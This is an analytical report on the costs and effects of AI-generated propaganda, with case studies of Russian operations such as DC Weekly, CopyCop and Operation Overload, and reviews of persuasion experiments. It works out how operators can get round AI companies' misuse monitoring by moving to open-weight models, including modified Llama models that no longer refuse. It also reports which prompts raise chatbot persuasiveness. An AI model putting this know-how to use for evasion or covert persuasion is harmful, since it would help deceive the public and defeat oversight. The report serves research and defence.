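Changes in the price of a token understate how much the cost has fallen, because cheap models can now do what only expensive ones could do before. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. It falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. None of these tests measures how convincingly a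 model can write posts in the voice of an ordinary person.

For influence operations, it hardly matters which estimate is right. If each draft needs a 500-token prompt and a 40-token answer, it costs about 0.007 cents with Luna, or $700 for 10 million posts. With Sol, it costs 0.14 cents, or $14,000 for the same number of posts. Users also pay for the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but 1,000 reasoning tokens would add only 0.05 cents to a post from Luna.

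With these prices, p = 1 and the other ranges unchanged, Musser's formula puts the cost of writing 10 million posts by hand at $4.4 million. With a model, the reviewers' wages come to about $890,000 and Luna costs $700. The average saving is 80%, or $3.5 million. In 2023, with a model that was usable 75% of the time, the saving was 67%, or $3 million. Falling prices and better models have raised the saving by 13 percentage points in three years.

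### The limit of 1 − 1/α

The reason for this small gain is that a person still checks every post. When inference is free and every draft is usable, a post costs w/(αL), so the saving can't exceed

1 − 1/α.

| Review speed-up (α) | Saving at p = 0.75 | Saving at p = 1 | Cost of a 44-cent post at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 22 cents |
| 5 | 73% | 80% | 8.8 cents |
| 10 | 87% | 90% | 4.4 cents |
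| 20 | 93% | 95% | 2.2 cents |

(Inference is left out of the table, which at current prices makes almost no difference.)

An operator can still save more by raising α. A model can now write a hundred varied posts from one prompt, which leaves the reviewer little to do except read. A 40-token post is about 30 words, so a person reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute could read 480 posts an hour. Compared with writing 15 an hour, that is an α of 32 and a limit of 97%. But somebody who reads at that pace for a whole shift isn't really checking the posts, so the practical limit is probably lower.

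The limit also assumes that the reviewer earns as much as the writer did. If a model lets an operator replace a fluent writer on $12 an hour with a reviewer on $4, the saving at α = 5 rises from 80% to 93%. But the $4 reviewer may not know the language well enough to notice when a draft sounds wrong.

Without a reviewer, the limit disappears, and the 10 million posts cost $700, a saving of 99.98%. Most discussions of propaganda that costs nothing assume this case, explicitly or not. If a person checks only a fraction f of the posts, the saving is about 1 − f/α, so checking one post in ten at α = 5 saves 98%.

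Whether the operator should drop the reviewer depends on how much a bad post costs. Musser's formula leaves this out, but it is simple to add a term h for the average cost in dollars of a bad post, which might, for instance, give away the account that posted it. Without a reviewer, a fraction 1 − p of the posts are bad, so the operator should drop the reviewer when (1 − p) × h is less than the cost of checking one post. In the $6-an-hour example, checking a post costs 8 cents, so dropping the reviewer pays if a bad post costs less than $8 at p = 0.99, or less than $80 at p = 0.999. A more reliable model therefore matters a good deal to an operator considering dropping the reviewer, but little to one who checks every post.

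Some operators stopped checking, or never started, when models were much worse than this. Musser notes that in spring 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which no reviewer would have let through. A few bad posts do little harm to an operation that only needs volume, but a single one could badly damage an operation that has spent months building up one believable local persona. Not every organisation wants to save money on reviewers, either. A manager in a ministry that rewards departments for the size of their staff has no reason to get rid of them.

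### What a ban costs

AI companies also try to raise the cost of misuse. They watch for people who use their models to run influence operations, and ban the accounts they catch. Musser represents this with two quantities. The detection rate, λ, is the chance that any one draft leads to a ban. The penalty, P, is what it costs the operator to get going again, which Musser puts at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. Each draft then carries an expected cost of P × λ, and a post costs

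(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p.

In the $6-an-hour example, a penalty of an hour and a quarter comes to $7.50. If one draft in 1,000 leads to a ban, this adds 0.75 cents to the 9 cents that a draft already costs, an increase of about 8%. If one in 100 does, it adds 7.5 cents and nearly doubles the cost. At a usable rate of 0.75, the model's cost advantage over writing by hand disappears when λ, the share of drafts that lead to a ban, reaches 2.8%.

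Across all of Musser's ranges, the average detection rate needed to deter operators completely is 4%, with an interval of 0.9% to 12%. At 4%, a ban comes after 25 drafts on average. The reviewer in the example gets through that many in 20 minutes, so a company would have to spot the operation almost as soon as it began, from a handful of posts that may each look innocent.

Even that would work only if the operator's sole alternative were writing by hand. An open-weight model runs on the operator's own machines, where its developer can't see what it writes or ban anyone. If the open-weight model is slightly worse, the operator discards a few more drafts. Suppose the company's model produces a usable draft 75% of the time and the open-weight model 70%. At 9 cents a draft, a usable post costs 12 cents with the company's model and 12.9 cents with the open-weight one. Monitoring can therefore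 add at most 0.9 cents a post to this operator's costs, because the operator would switch to the open-weight model if it added more.

For these two usable rates, Musser estimates the maximum cost of monitoring to an operator at $740,000 over 10 million posts, with an interval of $44,000 to $3 million. This looks too high. The formula gives about $96,000 with Musser's average inputs, and only about $930,000 with even the most expensive combination. Musser's own figure is under $250,000 for an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable as its rival, which is a wider gap than the one between these two rates. But even $740,000 is only about a quarter of the $3 million that the operator saves by using a model at all.

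There are two reasons to think monitoring achieves more than this. First, Musser's penalty covers only a worker's lost time. A company that finds an operation may also publish what it knows or share it with social media platforms, and the operator can then lose accounts that took far longer to build than a new login takes to set up. Second, operators don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser suspects many will use whatever is easiest, and the people OpenAI banned in 2026 were evidently still using a model that its developer could monitor.

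### How close the open-weight models are

Since 2023 the open-weight alternative has become much stronger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date of each major open-weight release with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

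Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. According to its *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, but at six to seven months for hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* gives the least favourable estimate, a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions. The difference might mean that some open-weight models do well on public tests partly because they have seen similar questions in training.

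Even a ten-month lag matters little to an operator who writes short posts. It would put the best open-weight model of December 2026 level with the best closed model of February 2026, which was already far ahead of the GPT-4 that Musser had in mind. The operator does not need a data centre either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

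Musser's formula depends on the gap between the two models' usable rates, which shrinks as both rates approach 1. If the closed model produces usable posts 99% of the time and the open-weight model 98%, and inference costs almost nothing, monitoring can add at most about $9,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

### Training a private model

A government could also avoid monitoring by training its own model. Musser compares this with fine-tuning, which means training an existing open-weight model further for a particular job. Suppose $600 of fine-tuning makes an open-weight model's output usable 85% of the time. An operator who would otherwise use an equally good monitored model, with a detection rate of 0.1%, recovers the $600 after about 130,000 posts (the interval is 38,000 to 420,000).

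For a model trained from scratch, Musser uses an outside estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 and assumes that every output is usable. Compared with the $600 model, it would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts, with an interval of 82 million to 1.1 billion. The largest national totals in the Twitter data were about 17 million. One well-known estimate is that the Chinese government produces 448 million comments a year, but the work is spread across so many offices that no single one would recover the cost. Anyone who trained a model would also risk an equally good free one appearing before the 410 millionth post.

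Training a private model would not have been worth the money in 2023. Compared with an open-weight model whose posts are already usable 98% of the time, a perfect private model saves the operator about 0.2 cents a post, so it would take about 2.5 billion posts to recover the $4.6 million cost. Musser found one case in which training would pay off quickly. A private model good enough to post without a reviewer would recover its cost after only 10.7 million posts if it replaced human writers. But an operator willing to post unchecked text can now use an open-weight model that is free to download.

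## What changed when real operations began using AI

Musser's formula estimates what an operator could save on each post. To see what operators actually gained, researchers need to follow an operation from well before it adopted a language model until well after. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies one such operation, DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet.

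### DC Weekly

DC Weekly had a professional template, fake journalists and a constant flow of news, most of it stolen. Until September 2023, its operators copied whole articles, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and at most replaced the original outlet's name with their own. They also added more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

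The BBC exposed the site in December 2023, with help from researchers at Clemson University. The researchers had already downloaded nearly everything the site had posted since June 2021. The study covers the 22,889 articles it posted from April to November 2023, an average of 94 a day.

The operators evidently didn't read every article before publishing it, and their carelessness made it possible to date the switch to AI. On 20 September 2023 the articles stopped matching other outlets' stories word for word, though many still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere the same day. One article from 20 September contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles ended with generated remarks about the model's instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans over Democrats.

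After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period mainly with the busier months before that drop to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The study also measured the range of topics. Software estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and these shares were used to calculate the article's entropy, which is zero for a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. For an article with only two topics, that is roughly a change from a 91 to 9 split to an 83 to 17 split (using natural logarithms). Entropy is an odd measure of a site's breadth, since a site with 28 articles on 28 different topics would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. After the switch, the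 operators took most of their stories from Fox News and Russian state media, some of which the model translated. A separate analysis found much more coverage of guns and crime in October than in June, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Finally, Wack and colleagues tested whether the AI articles were less convincing than the copied ones. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, each of whom saw articles from only one period. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. Coming this close is a respectable result for a 2023 model, because the copied articles came from established outlets.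 But with only ten articles from each period, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

### What the operators got for their money

If the operators spent the same amount as before while publishing 2.4 times as many articles, their cost per article fell by 58%. But nobody outside the operation knows what they spent, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out that other things changed at the same time. The two-month slump suggests that the operation was already changing, perhaps through a reorganisation. The Hamas attack on Israel, 17 days after the switch, also gave news sites more to publish.

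A bigger problem for the 58% figure is that copying was already almost free. Musser considered a GPT-4 price of $60 per million tokens, which is probably far more than the operators paid. At that price, feeding in a 1,000-token article and getting 1,000 tokens back would have cost 12 cents, or about $2,700 for all 22,889 articles. Copying and pasting costs even less, so the marginal cost of an article may well have gone up. If the operators did save money, it was probably on staff. The model also scored other outlets' stories for importance, which may have spared an editor the work of choosing them.

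Using a model instead of copying articles gave the operators original wording, so a reader who searched for a sentence would no longer find the source. The operators could also draw on more sources. Copying had limited them to outlets that already had the slant they wanted, whereas a model could add that slant to an ordinary news report.

If a human writer needs half an hour to rewrite an article, 94 articles a day would fill about six eight-hour shifts and cost roughly $7,700 a month at Musser's middle wage. DC Weekly's operators had never paid for such work, so the $7,700 is closer to a measure of the capability they gained than of money they saved.

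The study did not measure how many people read the AI articles. Wack and colleagues think the articles served mainly as a backdrop for the fabricated stories, which humans had carefully crafted. A fuller site may have made the yacht story easier to believe, but nobody has tested this.

### CopyCop

The operators went on to build many more sites. By March 2024, twelve of them had published over 19,000 articles, not counting those on DC Weekly, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The firm calls the network CopyCop, and Microsoft calls it Storm-1516. In June, Recorded Future (2024) reported 120 new sites with over 1,000 invented author profiles. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network added over 300 sites between January and September 2025.

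Doppelganger's sites cost $17 to $53 each. At that price, 300 sites would cost about $5,000 to $16,000 without any articles. Copying articles would also be cheap, but identical articles would make the sites easy to connect to one another. Original wording is therefore probably worth more to a large network than it was to DC Weekly alone.

CopyCop also shows how an operator can escape an AI company's monitoring. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, complained in January 2025 that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news. By then, the operators were probably running modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on their own servers, reportedly with money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The modifications stop the model from refusing requests, but they can also make it worse at following instructions. Some published articles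 included requests from the model for clearer instructions, or statements that it could not open websites. Recorded Future suspects that the modifications made such mistakes more likely. If so, the operators avoided bans but got a smaller share of usable articles, though the far better open-weight models of late 2026 should have reduced that loss.

The number of sites grew much faster than their use. Of 35 American sites that the network registered in January 2025, only six had carried one of its original stories or been mentioned on social media by September. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. In 2024, too, the stories that drew attention were written by people. Recorded Future noted that one post claiming Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home got over 250,000 views in 24 hours.

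The line between AI-generated background material and handmade fabrications has since blurred. In late 2023 the network filmed real people posing as whistleblowers. It has moved towards AI-generated personas and deepfake videos, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025). Microsoft counted over 1,000 AI-generated videos from the network in the first quarter of 2026, as The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports. Using a model in place of a paid actor and a camera crew saves much more per item than using one in place of copying and pasting.

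These fabrications reach large numbers of people. NewsGuard (2026), a company that tracks false claims, counted 12 false claims by the network about France and Germany in 2024 and 34 from January 2025 to February 2026, an increase from one a month to about two and a half. The 34 claims drew 274 million views on X, or about 8 million each. Some of those views presumably came from fake accounts or from people outside the two countries, so the number of real views within them was lower. Without a matching figure for 2024, we also cannot tell whether AI raised the audience for each claim. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* notes that much of the reach comes from influencers, and sometimes Western politicians, who pass the stories on.

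Even this distribution network doesn't always attract a large audience for what it promotes. It promoted REST Media, an "analytical" website that closed in March 2026. Most of the site's articles had drawn fewer than a thousand views, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*.

### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, makes short videos and images that appear to come from real news outlets. Two research groups, Reset Tech and Check First, counted 230 pieces of content from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 in a later eight-month period, a nearly fourfold increase from 19 to 73 a month. The operators made most of the later pieces with AI, and the researchers credited free consumer tools for the growth, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The researchers may also have become better at finding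 the campaign's work over time, which would exaggerate the increase.

The audience did not grow to match. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) examined about 300 of the campaign's accounts in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like. On X and TikTok, bots probably supplied most of the likes and reposts, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views.

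One video, which falsely claimed that USAID, the American aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine, got over 4.2 million views after conspiracy accounts shared it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*. The operators had made hundreds of other items that such accounts didn't share. Making more items might increase the chance that one of them catches on, which would give cheap content some value even if nearly all of it fails. But one success isn't enough evidence to estimate that chance.

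The pattern was similar in August 2026, when the campaign posted at least six videos ahead of the Swedish election. Each post had between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but Nazari and Smirnova, in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, concluded that a substantial share of the views probably came from fake accounts and that few real users engaged. The videos typically consisted of stock footage, text and ominous music, which an operator could have made cheaply without AI.

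Ordinary voters may not be the main audience, however. The campaign also sends its material straight to journalists and fact-checkers, apparently to waste their time or get them to publicise it. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts over 700 such emails since September 2024. Email costs almost nothing to send, so the supply of content could well be what limits this part of the campaign. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours the fact-checkers lost.

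### More output, and sometimes more views

| Operation | Earlier output | Later output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | Busier months before the switch | 2.4 times as many articles a day | Not measured for the AI articles |
| CopyCop, websites | 12 by March 2024 | Over 300 new ones, January–September 2025 | 6 of 35 US sites in active use |
| CopyCop, claims about France and Germany | 12 in 2024 | 34, January 2025–February 2026 | 274 million views on X for the later claims |
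| Operation Overload | 19 items a month | 73 items a month | Little real engagement, with one video at 4.2 million views |

DC Weekly is the only one of these cases that allows a clean comparison of output before and after AI. CopyCop was already using language models in early 2024, so its growth since then may be due as much to money or ambition as to better tools.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the research firm Graphika, reviewed these campaigns and several others. It found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but that quality remained low and few real people engaged. That conclusion covered CopyCop, whose impact Recorded Future called significant. The two assessments may differ because hardly anyone reads CopyCop's rewritten news, while a few of its fabricated stories spread widely. Such reviews are likely to make AI operations look clumsier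 than they are, because researchers can only study the ones they catch, and broken text and leaked prompts make an operation easier to catch.

The strongest evidence that mass-produced AI content can find an audience comes from channels that seem to have been run to attract views. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 coordinated channels that posted AI-made political videos in English and Russian and averaged over 70 million views each. People seeking views can cover whatever already gets clicks, while those running an influence operation have to promote a particular message, so they would probably attract fewer views with the same tools. Still, YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the channel, so an operator with no followers may be able to reach people on such platforms through content alone.

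### What practitioners say AI saves them

Output counts can't show what work AI replaces, so it helps to ask the people who do that work. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different study despite the similar title, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. The Indian participants included political consultants, influencers and advertisers who make such content. In Taiwan, they interviewed only people who work against it, such as fact-checkers and officials.

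Much of the work the Indian creators described involved turning one message into many. An influencer said that ChatGPT supplied more variety than a hired caption writer, which made paid posts less obvious as spam. A consultant demonstrated how a message that would once have been static text or a picture could become a video. Another consultant, from northern India, could now work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. The English was broken, but he could understand it. He also saved on staff and management.

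The founder of a research lab in Taiwan saw suspicious accounts arguing in fluent Chinese on a local forum while also arguing in fluent English in the United States. Foreign operators used to reveal themselves through mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones, and AI helps remove those mistakes. This gives a new capability to operators who could not hire convincing local writers at any price.

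AI lowered the cost of only part of the work. Indian operators still paid people to post the AI-written text, because that labour was cheap. Campaigns that needed to reach more people hired influencers or paid content farms, which build up audiences and sell access to them.

Daepp and colleagues argue that the price and quality of AI tools and the difficulty of distribution matter less than others have supposed, and that fear of prosecution and reputational damage did more to limit political deepfakes. Indian fact-checkers, for instance, saw use of one voice-cloning service drop after it introduced a $1 monthly fee, because paying tied users to their real identities. This argument applies best to people with a reputation to protect. A foreign operator using disposable accounts has less to fear, and none of the interviewees was known to be such an operator.

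Accounts can also have reputations. One participant hired an operation to post comments for her, then discovered that the same accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed.

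## Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

Cheaper text saves an operator money only if it persuades about as well as the text it replaces. If c is the cost of one exposure and q is the chance that an exposure changes somebody's mind, each changed mind costs

c / q.

In the port campaign this came to $500, and making the writing almost free lowered it only to $475. A message twice as persuasive, at the same price per post, would lower it from $500 to $250.

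Less persuasive text offsets the savings. If a model cuts an operation's total cost by a fraction s × r, the operator breaks even when the new text is less persuasive by the same fraction. The port contractor saves 5%, so it is worse off if the campaign loses more than 5% of its persuasiveness. For an operation that spends 40% of its budget on content and saves 80% of that, the limit is 32%.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

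Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with six that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, then had it write three new articles. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics. As a control, each also gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them.

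| What respondents read | Agreed with the main claim | Rise over control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

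Unedited GPT-3 raised agreement by 17% less than the original propaganda did. If posts about the port were that much less persuasive, each changed mind would cost the contractor $572 instead of $500, even though the writing was free. A little human work closed most of the gap. Discarding the two articles (out of 18) that never made the intended claim, or writing the prompt in better English, left a difference small enough to be chance.

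The 52.7% figure is less reliable. The "best" article on each topic was the one that had persuaded the most respondents, so it could be identified only after the survey. An operator would have to run a survey too, or be very good at judging which article will persuade. The best of three articles will also tend to look more persuasive than it is, because it wins partly by luck, and the original propaganda had only one article per topic, so its score got no such boost.

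The choice of claims probably explains part of the large effects. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few respondents would have had a settled view on this, and they answered just after reading an article that asserted it. Changing people's minds about abortion or a president they dislike is likely to be harder.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well. The survey on DC Weekly, which used articles a real operation had published using a later model, found no clear loss of persuasiveness. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of research on AI risks, concludes that AI-generated content is at least as persuasive as content made by non-experts, and that in static text it can match experts.

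For articles and posts, q probably stays about the same when a model replaces a competent writer, but many operations didn't have competent writers. The Internet Research Agency's English comments of 2014 were barely coherent, and replacing them with a model's could well have raised q, though no experiment has compared model output with such weak text.

### Conversations persuade more than messages

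A model can also respond to a reader's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

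Some participants only read a 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved average agreement by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. A conversation added another 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively, or roughly half as much again. (These are shifts in an average rating. Goldstein's 19.1 points are a rise in the share of people who agree, so the smaller numbers here don't mean that newer models persuade less.)

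Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the model and its instructions to find out what made a conversation more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Open-weight model, best of 12 candidate replies | 2.3 points |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
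| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Larger models were clearly more persuasive among open-weight models that had all received the same post-training, but not clearly so among the companies' own chatbots.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which candidate reply would persuade most. When this model chose its replies, a small version of Llama 3.1 persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Twelve drafts cost twelve times as much as one, but still very little at late-2026 prices. The training data would cost an operator more, because somebody has to hold tens of thousands of conversations and measure the results.

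On this evidence, an operator who pays analysts to profile every target for personalised messages would gain less than one point, while asking for facts in the prompt is free and adds more than two.

Factual-sounding claims explained much of the difference in persuasion between conditions. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up produced more of them without increasing persuasion. An operator can therefore get the effect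 without lying, though lying doesn't remove it.

A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots on voters. Six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In many other cases, the *Nature* and *Science* experiments moved opponents by 10 points or more (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The smaller American result fits the idea that people are harder to persuade about candidates they already know well.

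### Chatbots and campaign adverts

Unlike these experiments, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with what a campaign would otherwise buy, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The second, in November, used newer models and had them argue against whatever the participant already believed about immigration or the minimum wage. The table shows the rise in the share of participants who took the persuader's side, compared with a placebo group.

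| Persuader | August 2025, immigration | November 2025, both issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 22.4 points | 18.7 points |
| Gemini (Google) | 20.9 points | 14.7 points |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 19.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Grok (xAI) | 18.8 points | 11.8 points |
| Campaign advert | 13.5 points | Not tested |

On immigration, the average chatbot was 1.5 times as persuasive as the advert. The chatbots' advantage appeared larger on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points against 5.9, but that comparison is weaker evidence because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead took the advert's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The November figures are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way for Claude, though the ranking was much the same on both issues. All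 of these models now have more capable successors.

Asking for facts no longer reliably made models more persuasive. It helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points with a plain prompt to 11.0 with the kind of instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. An operator can't assume that last year's best prompt will work best on a new model, and needs to do more testing to find out what does.

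The advert also took much less of the audience's time. In August the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read, and participants also had to type answers. The advert had two-thirds of the effect in a minute or less. A campaign can buy views of an advert that short by the thousand, but it can't buy seven-turn political conversations that way.

### The price of passing as a person

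Influence operations usually pass their chatbots off as people, such as a fisherman near a port, and this limits what the models can do.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched British participants with either an AI or a human without telling them which. The humans included ordinary people recruited online, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the fundraisers and 4.7 for the ordinary people.

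The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Participants also rated the limited AI as more human. An operator who runs a believable persona therefore has to give up most of the model's advantage over an expert.

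The slowed-down AI still moved people by about 9.7 points, roughly twice as much as the ordinary recruits, who resemble the staff an operation hires more than champion debaters do. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different rounds of the experiments. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, which would cost $1.28 for a worker on Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour. Even the fast, long-winded AI would cost only about 0.2 cents per conversation using GPT-6 Luna. Much of that saving disappears if a person has to approve each reply.

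Most operations, though, post short messages to strangers and never get into a conversation. If the effect shrinks in proportion to length, GPT-4o's 6.1 points become 0.9 points for a 30-word post. This is only a guess, since the first few words of a message may persuade more than later ones, but the large effects in these experiments came from much longer encounters.

### Outside the experiment

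In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants who had agreed to take part about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. An influence operation has to get people's attention some other way, and any estimate of dollars per persuaded voter has to include the cost of getting it. The researchers suspect that exposure matters more than persuasiveness for mass influence, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them.

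The participants also had no particular reason to distrust the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, after warning some of them that the model was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, and people who had seen it wrote more and argued more. The same loss in the port campaign would raise the cost of a changed mind from $500 to $694, far more than cheap writing saves. A covert operation avoids this loss until it is exposed. Once readers know that a foreign government is behind an account, they presumably distrust it more than they would a chatbot they suspect of party bias.

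The effect of these conversations fades. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In September 2026 the researchers went back to participants in the later experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This matters less to an operator who wants to sway a vote next week, but if an operator needs opinions to stay changed for most of a year, each lasting change costs nearly seven times as much as it would if the immediate effect had lasted.

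Some studies ask people how persuasive or credible a text seems, which does not show whether it changed their opinion. Only 38.7% of Goldstein's respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet 47.4% of those who read it agreed with its claim. Ratings and opinions often move together, as when DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning lowered both. But people are poor judges of what they have just read. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

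Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated. In their own test, the AI did raise donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

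It is safest to assume that a current model writes short posts that persuade as well as a competent human writer's, and better than those of a writer who struggles with the language. In private conversations, a model might have a larger effect, perhaps twice that of ordinary hired staff, if the operator can find people willing to talk.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI companies disagree on whether persuasion belongs among the severe dangers they track. OpenAI listed it as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company watches for dangerous capabilities. The other three were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion that April. The company now handles it through rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning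 and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the category exploratory in March 2026, when it described tests that measure people's attitudes before and after an AI tries to steer them. The category remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April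 2026. OpenAI, meanwhile, has continued to ban and publicise the influence operations it finds.

A model that writes ordinary posts very cheaply would probably not meet a threshold based on substantial changes in belief. Neither company's policy applies to an operator who trains a small open-weight model to persuade.

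## The cost of fake accounts that last

Even a persuasive post needs an account to publish it. An operator has to register each fake account, keep the platform from removing it, and make it pass as a person whom others listen to. A language model does almost nothing to make registration cheaper, because registering depends mainly on having a phone number. It may help an account avoid removal, because the account's posts no longer repeat those of the operator's other accounts. Its largest effect is to reduce the daily work of running a persona, though it can't supply followers.

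### Registering an account

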